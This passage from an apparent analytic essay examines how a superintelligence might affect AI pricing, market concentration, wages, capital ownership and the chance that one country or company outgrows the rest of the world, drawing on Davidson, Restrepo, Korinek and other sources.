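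This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speeding up one task mostly moves the delay to the next. It gives less support to the idea that institutions cause the delay, because reviewing code takes skilled people's time and users have limited attention for new programs, whatever the rules are.

Another possible reason for slow adoption is that the models still aren't good enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. So a firm that gives AI only small jobs may be judging it correctly.

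A superintelligence would remove that last obstacle by definition. It could also do most of the other 64 per cent of the work in the software example, since planning and testing are kinds of thinking too. If it did everything almost instantly except the 5 per cent that a person still had to do, such as signing off the result, the team could release software twenty times as fast. Progress would stay near the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect only if people insisted on keeping a large share of the work for themselves.

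Outside software, more of the delay comes from things that intelligence can't speed up. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, concrete has to set, and courts and licensing bodies keep their own timetables. A superintelligence might design smaller trials or fill in every form perfectly, but a legislature that wanted people to stay in charge of medical decisions could still require a doctor's signature. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that such rules exist because people want them, so more capable machines don't make them go away.

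Their argument is weaker where the owner can avoid existing organisations. If ten million copies can staff a new bank, nobody has to persuade an old one to reorganise, although the new bank would still need a licence and customers who trusted it. The argument is weakest where the user needs nobody's consent. Hackers don't wait for approval, generals at war may not either, and an AI developer can use its newest model for its own research the day training finishes, unless it has committed to wait. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared. The companies that build a superintelligence could therefore use it extensively for months or years while hospitals, schools and most other firms were still working out how to use it.

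## Prices, wages and profits when one company, a few or everyone supplies the AI

When the owners of a superintelligence sell its work, the number of competing sellers heavily affects how buyers, workers and owners divide the gains. As a simple example, suppose AI work sells by the hour, each hour costs the seller $10 in chips and electricity, and demand follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of hours sold. The buyer who values an hour most would pay almost $100 for it, and other buyers would pay less and less. A buyer gains the difference between the most they would have paid and the price.

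If many sellers compete, anyone who charges more than $10 loses customers to someone who charges less, so the price settles at $10. Buyers take 90 hours and together gain ½ × 90 × 90 = $4,050. A single seller that charges everyone the same price P earns (P − 10) × (100 − P), which is largest when P is $55. Two rivals that each choose how much to supply end up at 30 hours each, because if one supplies 30, the other earns most by supplying 30 too. A single seller that knows what every buyer would pay can charge each of them that amount.

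| Market | Price | Hours sold | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing sellers | $10 | 90 | $4,050 | $0 | $4,050 |
| Two rivals choosing quantities | $40 | 60 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $3,600 |
| One seller, one price | $55 | 45 | $1,012.50 | $2,025 | $3,037.50 |
| One seller who prices each buyer separately | $10 to $100 | 90 | $0 | $4,050 | $4,050 |

Competing sellers and the seller who prices each buyer separately both sell 90 hours, so a survey of AI use would find no difference. But buyers keep all the gains when sellers compete, and the owner keeps them when it prices each buyer separately. Billions of people could therefore use a superintelligence every day and be hardly better off if its owner set prices this way.

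The seller of a superintelligence might come close to knowing exactly what each buyer would pay. It could, for example, charge a law firm a percentage of the fees saved. Today, developers mostly charge businesses a flat price per token, which Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets as a choice to win users now and profit later.

A weaker rival can protect buyers even if nobody switches to it. Suppose competing hosts sell an open-weight model that is half as useful to every buyer and costs half as much to run, $5 an hour. A buyer who values an hour of the best AI at $80 could get $40 of value from the open model for $5, a gain of $35, so the owner of the best AI can charge that buyer at most $45. Across the market, buyers keep half of the $4,050.

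### How many sellers can survive

This example leaves out the cost of creating the AI. Sellers who charge $10 never recover what they spent on training, so perfect competition can't last unless someone else pays for it. When n sellers choose quantities, each earns (90/(n + 1))² before training costs, which is $900 with two sellers, $324 with four and $225 with five. If training costs $300, four sellers can each cover it, but five can't. If the cost triples to $900, only two can. If the number of buyers also triples, four sellers can cover it again.

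*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the same contest between costs and demand. Spending on computing power for the leading models had grown about threefold a year, which pushes the industry towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. The market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell which would grow faster. Demand has kept up lately. According to *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), a venture capital firm's report, businesses were spending on AI at a rate of $177 billion a year by September 2026, 5.4 times as much as a year earlier. That is $1.70 for every dollar spent on developing models. The $1.70 also has to cover the cost of running the models, so it doesn't show that developers make a profit.

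*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that in markets of this kind, only the first few competitors lower prices much. In the example, the price falls from $55 with one seller to $28 with four, but only from about $18 with ten to about $13 with twenty-five.

Even two sellers can be enough to bring the price down to $10 if buyers regard their products as interchangeable, because each can gain the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. They feared a repeat of the contests between internet platforms in the early 2000s, when many firms entered and lost money for years until one or a few survived and began to charge monopoly prices.

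Some of the forces behind those monopolies are weaker in AI. People join a social network because their friends use it, but one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. But developers do learn from their users' data. In a model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), this learning tips the industry towards monopoly once it is strong enough relative to how quickly old data loses its value. Korinek and Vipra, however, cite a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which laggards can benefit more than leaders if each extra piece of data adds much less than the one before.

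Events in the market fit Gans's model better. In September 2023 only OpenAI had a model as good as GPT-4, and fourteen months later sixteen developers had models better than GPT-4. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of that marketplace at some point in 2025, and the top model usually lost its lead within a few months.

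Businesses can also easily change supplier. More than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90 per cent of their work to one. But they don't keep using the same one. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Axios that a new model can move billions of dollars of spending from one developer to another within a month (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*).

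Switching could become harder as AI agents learn the details of each customer's business. The greater risk is that a leader's AI improves itself so quickly that customers have no comparable supplier to switch to, even if switching is easy. Korinek and Vipra think this could create a large monopoly.

### Market shares and prices in 2026

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what businesses spend on direct access to models, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 per cent. The sum of the squared shares, a common measure of concentration, rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

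These shares are uncertain. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its report is based on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that OpenRouter examined about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, and that Anthropic's share of their combined spending fell from three quarters in January to about half in September. Menlo's shares imply 64 per cent. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that 44.8 per cent of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in October, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI. All these sources put Anthropic and OpenAI far ahead, but they differ on how the two compare.

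A large market share doesn't prove a company can overcharge, since efficient firms also win customers, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns in its review of the research on concentration. Prices are better evidence, and they have been falling. An index of token prices from the data company Silicon Data fell 54 per cent between late May and October, to less than $1 per million tokens. Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48 per cent from its February peak. Part of each fall came from customers moving to cheaper models and agents rereading stored text at a discount, so the indexes don't show how much the price of any one model fell.

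Comparisons at a fixed level of ability avoid that problem. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given score falls thirteenfold a year. The fall is steepest just after a new level of ability appears, at 66 per cent a quarter, and later slows to 32 per cent, according to *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* (2026). Over a year, the first rate would make something 75 times cheaper and the second nearly five times cheaper.

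The best available performance has become more expensive over the same years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running the record-holding model on three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the strongest models use far more tokens on each question. Developers can therefore charge a lot for a new ability, but only for a short time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier, and Luna did better on 9 of the 23 tests in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). OpenAI soon cut Luna's price by 80 per cent.

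Open-weight models are part of the reason. They handle 19 per cent of American businesses' tokens but receive only 4 per cent of the spending, because they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, yet never reached 30 per cent of use. Buyers must therefore value something in closed models that the tests don't measure, perhaps reliability or support.

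Buyers have kept most of the benefit of lower prices so far. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when the price of a model falls by 1 per cent, its use rises by slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run, so total spending hardly changes. Similarly, Ramp's customers paid 21 per cent less per token on average in October, and their AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent. Buyers' gains depend on the leading company having competitors only months behind it. If a superintelligence had no close substitute, its buyers would face the single seller in the example.

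### Wages when AI competes with workers

Many buyers of AI are also workers who compete with it. If an hour of AI does a job exactly as well as an hour of a person's work, nobody will pay the person more than the price of the AI. In the example, that limits the wage to $10 when many sellers compete, $40 with two rivals and $55 with one seller. Cheap AI for everyone is therefore the worst of these outcomes for a person whose job it can do, though that person also gains as a customer. A monopolist's high price would protect wages much as a tariff does. A seller who priced each buyer separately would not protect them, because it could match any worker's offer above $10.

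AI can also raise the value of a person's work. An accountant whose AI does the bookkeeping may serve three times as many clients and earn more. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to analyse whether AI raises or lowers wages. It measures how readily employers replace labour with AI when AI becomes relatively cheaper. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, if σ is above 1. It finds that wages themselves fall only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If α is one third, wages fall only when σ is above 3.

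Between 1 and 3, wages rise while the labour share falls. For example, if an economy's income grew from $100 to $200 and its wages from $60 to $90, workers would be 50 per cent better off, but their share would drop from 60 to 45 per cent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds this combination in past data, where a smaller labour share lowers wages directly but also goes with higher output, which raises them. Workers whose whole jobs AI can do may not share in this average gain.

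A superintelligence could in principle do everyone's job. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where enough compute can replace any kind of human work. Each worker then earns at most the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If compute rents for $2 a unit and an hour of accounting takes ten units, an accountant can earn up to $20 an hour. If a better program does the same work with one unit, the limit falls to $2.

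Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as the arts or hospitality, which doesn't. Compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people, while some supplementary work may be left to people. In both kinds of work, pay can't exceed the cost of the compute that could do the job, because employers would otherwise automate it. Output grows with the supply of compute but wages don't, so the labour share falls towards zero.

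A rough calculation shows how soon that could happen. By Restrepo's estimates, a human brain performs between a thousand trillion and a million trillion operations per second. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, each of which performs roughly a thousand trillion per second. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, its computing power will match that of eight billion brains between about 2031 and 2037. In Restrepo's model, labour could then receive at most half of all income, and two years later at most about 8 per cent. The dates assume that AI uses compute as efficiently as a brain does and can do physical work.

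Restrepo also proves that, in a competitive market, workers as a group earn at least as much as before. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off, so employers would have to pay them that much. The guarantee covers total earnings, so nurses might gain while accountants lose. It fails if the zone needs something scarce that AI needs too. For example, a farming community can't go back to its old life if data centres outbid it for land and electricity.

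Restrepo replies that AI would help produce more energy and usable land, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. That helps a farmer who owns the fields, but a tenant farmer could lose the wage and pay a higher rent.

Wages and the labour share also depend on how fast automation arrives. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes models in which the labour share stays stable as long as automation isn't too quick. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages depend on a race between automation and investment. When investment keeps up, the remaining human tasks become more valuable and wages rise. When automation outpaces investment, too many people compete for the few tasks left. If machines eventually do every task, wages in the model collapse, even after decades of growth.

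*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) objects that robots may never master some essential physical work. In its version of the model, if such work accounts for 30 per cent of the value of output, people keep 30 per cent of all income, and wages grow as fast as the economy. This is plausible for the early years of a superintelligence, which might design a bridge long before it could build one without people. But a superintelligence could also design better robots, so it's risky to assume this would last.

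### Who owns the compute, chips and land

If the labour share becomes small, people's incomes depend more on what they own than on their wages. Suppose output per person is $1 million a year, wages are 5 per cent of it, and the rest goes to the owners of compute. If everyone owns an equal share of the compute, everyone gets $1 million. If 1 per cent of people own it all, each of them receives about $95 million and everybody else lives on $50,000. Both societies use the same AI at the same price, and both could be perfectly competitive.

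Competition among AI developers doesn't remove this problem, because it passes the profit on to the owners of whatever is scarce. In the example, the $10 that sellers spend on each hour of AI goes to the suppliers of chips, electricity and land. If chips are short, their owners can charge well above what the chips cost to make. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for graphics chips in data centres, when the developers buying them were hardly covering their costs. Five American companies now own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A country that has neither chips nor much land and energy to sell would be in a similar position to a person without property.

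### Small firms or trillion-dollar fortunes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that superintelligence should be in everyone's hands. He predicts that widely available AI would create jobs because people could start businesses without raising much money, and that small firms would then make up more of the economy, according to Entrepreneur's summary of his essay (*Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He also describes a risk that the economy gets stuck in a state of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", with lasting job losses, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

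Amodei and Zuckerberg agree about small firms. Amodei expects single individuals to build billion-dollar companies and reports that teams of a few people already have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But such firms are weak evidence for Zuckerberg's claim about jobs, because a company with five staff and $200 million in revenue has created only five jobs and may have taken customers from companies that employed hundreds.

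It is hard to credit AI with the growth in new American firms so far. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.4 million in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The number stayed above 5 million through 2024 but didn't rise sharply again. Most of these businesses never hire anyone.

Heavy use of AI is also concentrated in a few companies. Ramp reports that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these businesses are backed by venture capital. They spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm. If AI were mainly replacing the need for capital, one would expect more of the heavy users to be firms without venture capital.

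Better AI doesn't necessarily favour small firms either. In the theoretical model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), each firm tends towards the size at which output per member is highest. More competent AI raises output at every size without changing which size is best. That depends on how well the firm's people and AIs coordinate. If AI agents are much easier to coordinate than people, companies could become larger.

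Small firms that build on someone else's model may find that their supplier becomes a competitor. Menlo Ventures estimates that annual sales of the AI developers' own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion within a year, while sales of other companies' coding tools grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion. Independent firms can evidently grow, but the developers took more than two thirds of the market.

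In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers with official records, and found that chatbots had not changed average pay or hours by more than about 1 per cent. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in American payroll records that, since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. Neither study covers the AI agents of 2026, which overtook human users on OpenRouter in February and now account for 80 per cent of the tokens there.

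Menlo Ventures found that 55 per cent of AI spending came from new budgets rather than from money previously spent on software or staff. This is some evidence against mass replacement of workers so far, but a company that decides not to hire a graduate doesn't record that as an AI expense.

AI investment added an estimated $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Angelo quotes. A rough calculation shows that trillion-dollar fortunes are plausible. American employers paid their workers $15.7 trillion in 2025, according to Big Technology. Suppose one company earned a tenth of that in revenue and kept 30 per cent of the revenue as profit. At twenty times its annual profit, the company would be worth about $9.4 trillion, and a founder with 15 per cent of the shares would have $1.4 trillion.

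The calculation's weakest assumption is its profit margin. If several companies sold equally good systems, competition would remove most of that margin, and the founder's stake would be worth far less. Amodei's warning is therefore most likely to come true if one developer gets far ahead, or if a few people own the scarce chips and energy.

Zuckerberg's small firms could exist in that world too. Millions of people might run one-person businesses on a rented superintelligence, and its owner might charge each of them nearly everything the system added to their income. To prosper, they would need a choice of suppliers as well as access. They would also need customers with money to spend, who could be scarce if wages have collapsed and most people own no share of the compute.

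## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country whose companies own most of the chips and sell most of the AI could become far richer than the others without threatening anybody. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country might end up producing nearly all of the world's output, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a runaway leader.

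### How a larger economy pulls away

Modern economies have doubled in size roughly every 30 years. Economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. American output is about eight times British output, and if both economies keep doubling every 30 years, the ratio will be the same in a century.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. At present a country can spend extra output on more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers to run them. If machines are the workers, extra output buys extra labour, which produces still more output. He represents the result with an equation in which larger economies grow faster:

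Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, and t is the number of years since then. The economy's growth rate is a constant, k, times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose one economy produces 100, another produces 50, and k is 0.0001. They start out growing at 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
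|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 50 | 200 | 67 | 3 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, which is impossible, so it can only describe a period before growth runs into limits of energy, materials or technology. The smaller economy follows the same path 100 years behind. A constant delay becomes an enormous gap once growth is fast enough, as with two AI developers a few months apart.

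In Davidson's more realistic case, a country with 50 per cent more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 per cent a year. If output later doubles every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, its lead amounts to seven doublings. It then produces about 128 times as much as its rival, or more than 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output.

### Trade and the need for half the world

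The equation assumes that each country grows entirely on its own resources. Countries that trade can use one another's machines and inventions, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. Suppose the economy of 100 faces three economies of 50 that trade freely among themselves. Together they start at 150 and initially grow at 1.5 per cent, and after 50 years they produce 600 while the large economy produces 200. Its share of the total has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent.

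To outgrow everyone else, a country needs more than half of world output, alone or with its partners. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share above half, and he cites Britain as a precedent, since its share of world output rose about eightfold as it industrialised. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of the total. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two thirds.

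Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, but this took four centuries. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the share was already about 3 per cent in 1700 and reached 9 per cent in 1870, so it only tripled over the period that includes the Industrial Revolution. A threefold gain relative to everyone else would bring the United States to half of world output and China to about 43 per cent.

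Britain's growth was also slow by modern standards. According to Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, its output per person grew by 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, compared with 0.13 per cent over the previous six centuries. Broadberry thinks Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy seldom shrank. By the late nineteenth century other countries were imitating its methods, and by the early twentieth the United States had a higher income per person. This precedent suggests that an early industrialiser can pull well ahead of other countries, but Britain never came near producing half of world output.

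A bloc of countries might outgrow the rest of the world sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output. They would lose that majority if any one of them left, even Australia, which produces 1.5 per cent. Each member could therefore demand a generous portion of the gains for staying, at least until AI had raised the bloc's share of world output.

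### Foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on the factories of TSMC in Taiwan, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what these companies know. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. In that case, a leader that had more than half of the world's output before the break would still have more than half afterwards. Output would also soon recover if it was doubling every year or even every few weeks. The leader could instead withdraw gradually, or threaten to leave to get a deal that let it keep outgrowing the others.

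The assumption of equal losses favours the leader. The other countries could keep trading with one another, so they would probably lose less than the country that had cut itself off. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two thirds of its production and everyone else lost one third of theirs, the leader's share would fall to about 43 per cent, which would be too small for it to outgrow the others.

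### Copying by followers

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is copying. A country behind the technological frontier can buy or copy what countries at the frontier had to invent. Japan, South Korea and later China grew much faster than the United States this way in the second half of the twentieth century, which economists call catch-up growth. A country with a tenth of the leader's income that grows at 7 per cent a year while the leader grows at 2 per cent draws level in about 48 years, though in practice growth slows as the follower runs out of things to copy. Catch-up growth can make a poor country grow quickly, whereas in Davidson's equation a small economy grows slowly because of its size.

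The economist Benjamin Jones, in a review of an earlier report by Davidson, notes that most of the world's people live in countries that haven't managed to use existing technology, and that consumption there is five to twenty times lower than in the richest countries, or even a hundred times lower. He blames governance for much of this. Copying may therefore help countries with capable engineers, factories and governments keep up much more than it helps the rest. A leader in AI could fail to outgrow Germany or China and still leave most other countries far behind.

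To prevent copying, the leader would have to protect both its AI and the products its AI designs, because a foreign buyer can take a robot or a chip apart. Each sale abroad makes the seller richer but also helps the buyer become a competitor, so a government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid its companies many profitable deals. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so, and expects many Americans to dislike a policy that made them and friendly democracies poorer. He thinks two other routes are more likely. A small group might seize power and run the economy through obedient AIs, or the United States and its allies might extend today's export controls on AI chips until they had outgrown the authoritarian countries.

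### Where the factories are

Davidson also gives a reason to expect AI's benefits to spread. A superintelligence could supply almost unlimited thinking, but thinking is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would therefore sell their AI's services abroad. For example, an American system might show German workers how to build robots with the machines their factory already has. Those first robots would be in Germany and would help build the next ones there.

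The German owners would keep more of the gains if several companies competed to sell the AI. Either way, the factories would be in Germany, and the German government could tax them. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose enormous revenue and Chinese competitors might take their customers.

Kokotajlo agrees that the leader would sell abroad but doubts that this would help the buyers much. He thinks a developer with the only superintelligence would keep its best systems and machines for itself and sell the second-best, which would still be far better than anything else on the market. It would spend the revenue on raw materials and labour to build a robot industry that could soon grow without buying either. Once that industry was larger than everybody else's combined, it would no longer need customers. He thinks even a small country could do this with a head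 start of months or years, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson replies that a company such as ASML could refuse to cooperate and wait for the second developer to catch up. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to find a way around any single supplier, perhaps by outbidding it for parts. They disagree largely about timing. Both accept that followers could nearly catch up if software reached its limits many years before robots transformed industry.

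A leading country with a quarter of the world's industrial capital would have to triple it to match the rest of the world, which takes about 1.6 doublings. Davidson estimates that machines and factories would double about once a year just after AI can do all human work, so the leader would need 19 months. If they doubled every month, it would need about seven weeks. A six-month lead would be enough only in the second case. Both rough figures favor the leader because they assume that other economies don't grow and that all of the leader's new factories are at home.

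### The precedent and the prize in space

Outgrowing the world would also give the winners a reason to fear one another. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them trade only among themselves until the other 49 have a negligible share. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to exclude the 49 in the first place.

Davidson answers that some groups would take the risk, as coup plotters do. Others might share an ideology that gives them no reason to split again, or use AI to make promises they couldn't break. Within a single country, the government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. The last answer is probably the most reliable, but it doesn't apply to a bloc of countries, and the only group that now produces half of world output is a bloc with more than thirty governments.

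Davidson concludes, with little confidence, that the leading country or bloc probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether anyone would make that effort.

The lead might also be temporary, because growth on Earth would eventually reach its limits and the followers would then catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could stay dominant permanently. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of those resources, in proportion to its output. A country with 60 per cent of output could also claim 90 per cent of the resources if arriving first gave it a large enough advantage, but Davidson leaves open how large that advantage would be.

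### Whether one company could do it

A company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control almost all of the world's thinking power, but it would still need machines and factories.

The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. Davidson imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. That $1 trillion is about 25 times what Anthropic spends on compute in a year at its latest rate. If the capital could reproduce itself once a month, it would grow to $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubled once a year, the company would need nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion.

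Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely. He later became less sceptical, because the company would design its robots with the AI it had at the end of an intelligence explosion, which would be much stronger than what it had at the start. A company could also refuse every trade that helped its competitors, which would be hard for a country full of competing firms. But a government would have an obvious security interest in stopping a company from gaining so much industrial power on its territory. Davidson considers the outcome plausible but unlikely.

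### Economists who doubt the acceleration

All of this requires growth to speed up enormously, and most economists don't expect it to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even in that scenario they expected growth of about 3.5 per cent, though their range for 2050 ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

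Their reasons included the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, and the decades it took electricity and computers to raise productivity. They answered before most of the advances of 2026, which might have changed the 14 per cent figure but not necessarily the forecast for the rapid scenario, since that scenario already assumed very capable machines.

Daron Acemoglu is more pessimistic, estimating that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his annual rate. Both estimates are far below what one country would need to outgrow the rest of the world.

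Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain the doubts with a model of "weak links". Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and a surplus of one can't fully replace another. A builder with a million perfect blueprints and one bricklayer still builds slowly. Their parameter σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and they set it at 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at work that accounts for a share s of national income, total output would rise by a factor of

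(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Work that people could do remotely at a computer accounts for perhaps a third of American income. If s is one third, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. That would take the United States from 25 to about 28 per cent of world output. The result is sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple and the American share would pass half.

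In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and explodes around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A country that grew at 10 per cent while the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent would still need about 17 years to go from a quarter of world output to half, which would give other countries plenty of time to copy it.

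Benjamin Jones thinks growth of 30 per cent a year is very unlikely for similar reasons. A farmer with one combine harvester can now bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours, but the effect on national income is modest because corn has become cheap. More self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Aeroplane owners and pilots would resist whatever made them obsolete. Davidson replied that incomes could rise a long way without exotic inventions. Average income is about $10,000 a year and some people already spend $1 million, so raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take 18 years at 30 per cent a year.

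Davidson's reply shows that people could find uses for the extra output, but it doesn't remove the bottlenecks in producing it. Still, the two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest, because growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines do every essential task, which is the situation Davidson assumes. It remains unclear how quickly a superintelligence could build robots good enough to remove the physical bottlenecks. If that took decades, one country could hardly keep its methods secret throughout.

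AI might let a country damage a rival's economy long before the country could outproduce that rival. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that if an economy is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link may do enormous damage. A country whose AI was superhuman only at hacking, for example, might be able to cripple a rival's financial system.

### Forecasts of gaps between countries

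International agencies study a milder version of the problem, in which existing kinds of AI change growth by a few percentage points. Even then, if AI raised growth from 2 to 4 per cent in a rich country and from 2 to 2.5 per cent in a poor one, the ratio of the rich country's income to the poor one's would rise by more than 40 per cent in 25 years.

The United Nations Development Programme warned in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse a 50-year trend of many poorer countries narrowing the gap with richer ones. It estimates that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, but expects the gains to go mainly to countries that already have skills, computing power and capable governments. Only one in four urban residents of the region, and fewer than one in five rural residents, can use basic spreadsheet functions, according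 to Schellekens's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025).

Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for the region, expects poorer countries to gain less from AI and to have less money for the people it displaces. A rich country can pay to retrain its office workers, while Viet Nam and the Philippines may lose jobs in exposed industries without having the budget for retraining. His evidence is the International Monetary Fund's 2023 AI Preparedness Index, which shows that rich countries are much better prepared on average. The index measures readiness, so it can't show how large the income gap will become.

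Convergence was already faltering for reasons other than AI. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that its global index of health, education and income rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 annually before 2020. Conflict, food shortages and extreme weather have held back recovery, and the poorest countries are falling furthest behind, according to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026).

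*World Development Report 2026* (World Bank, 2026) is more hopeful. It argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building trillion-dollar models. They can use "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, to help nurses screen patients and to give farmers better weather forecasts. The report also advises them to adapt these tools to local languages and institutions and to avoid depending on a single supplier. The American order of June 2026, which cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's strongest models, shows the risk of such dependence.

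Small AI could make people in poor countries healthier and more productive even as the gap with rich countries widened. Neither agency's forecasts cover a superintelligence. If Davidson is right that its thinking would be worth most alongside factories, workers and raw materials, a country with mines or a large manufacturing industry would have something to sell to the superintelligence's owners, while a country that relies on call centres and routine office work would be competing with the superintelligence.

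## Political power inside a country

A country can become very rich while most of its people lose their influence over its government. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate as soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers. Most arguments about AI and political power start from the idea that advanced AI could fill these roles instead, so a ruler could govern without most people's consent.

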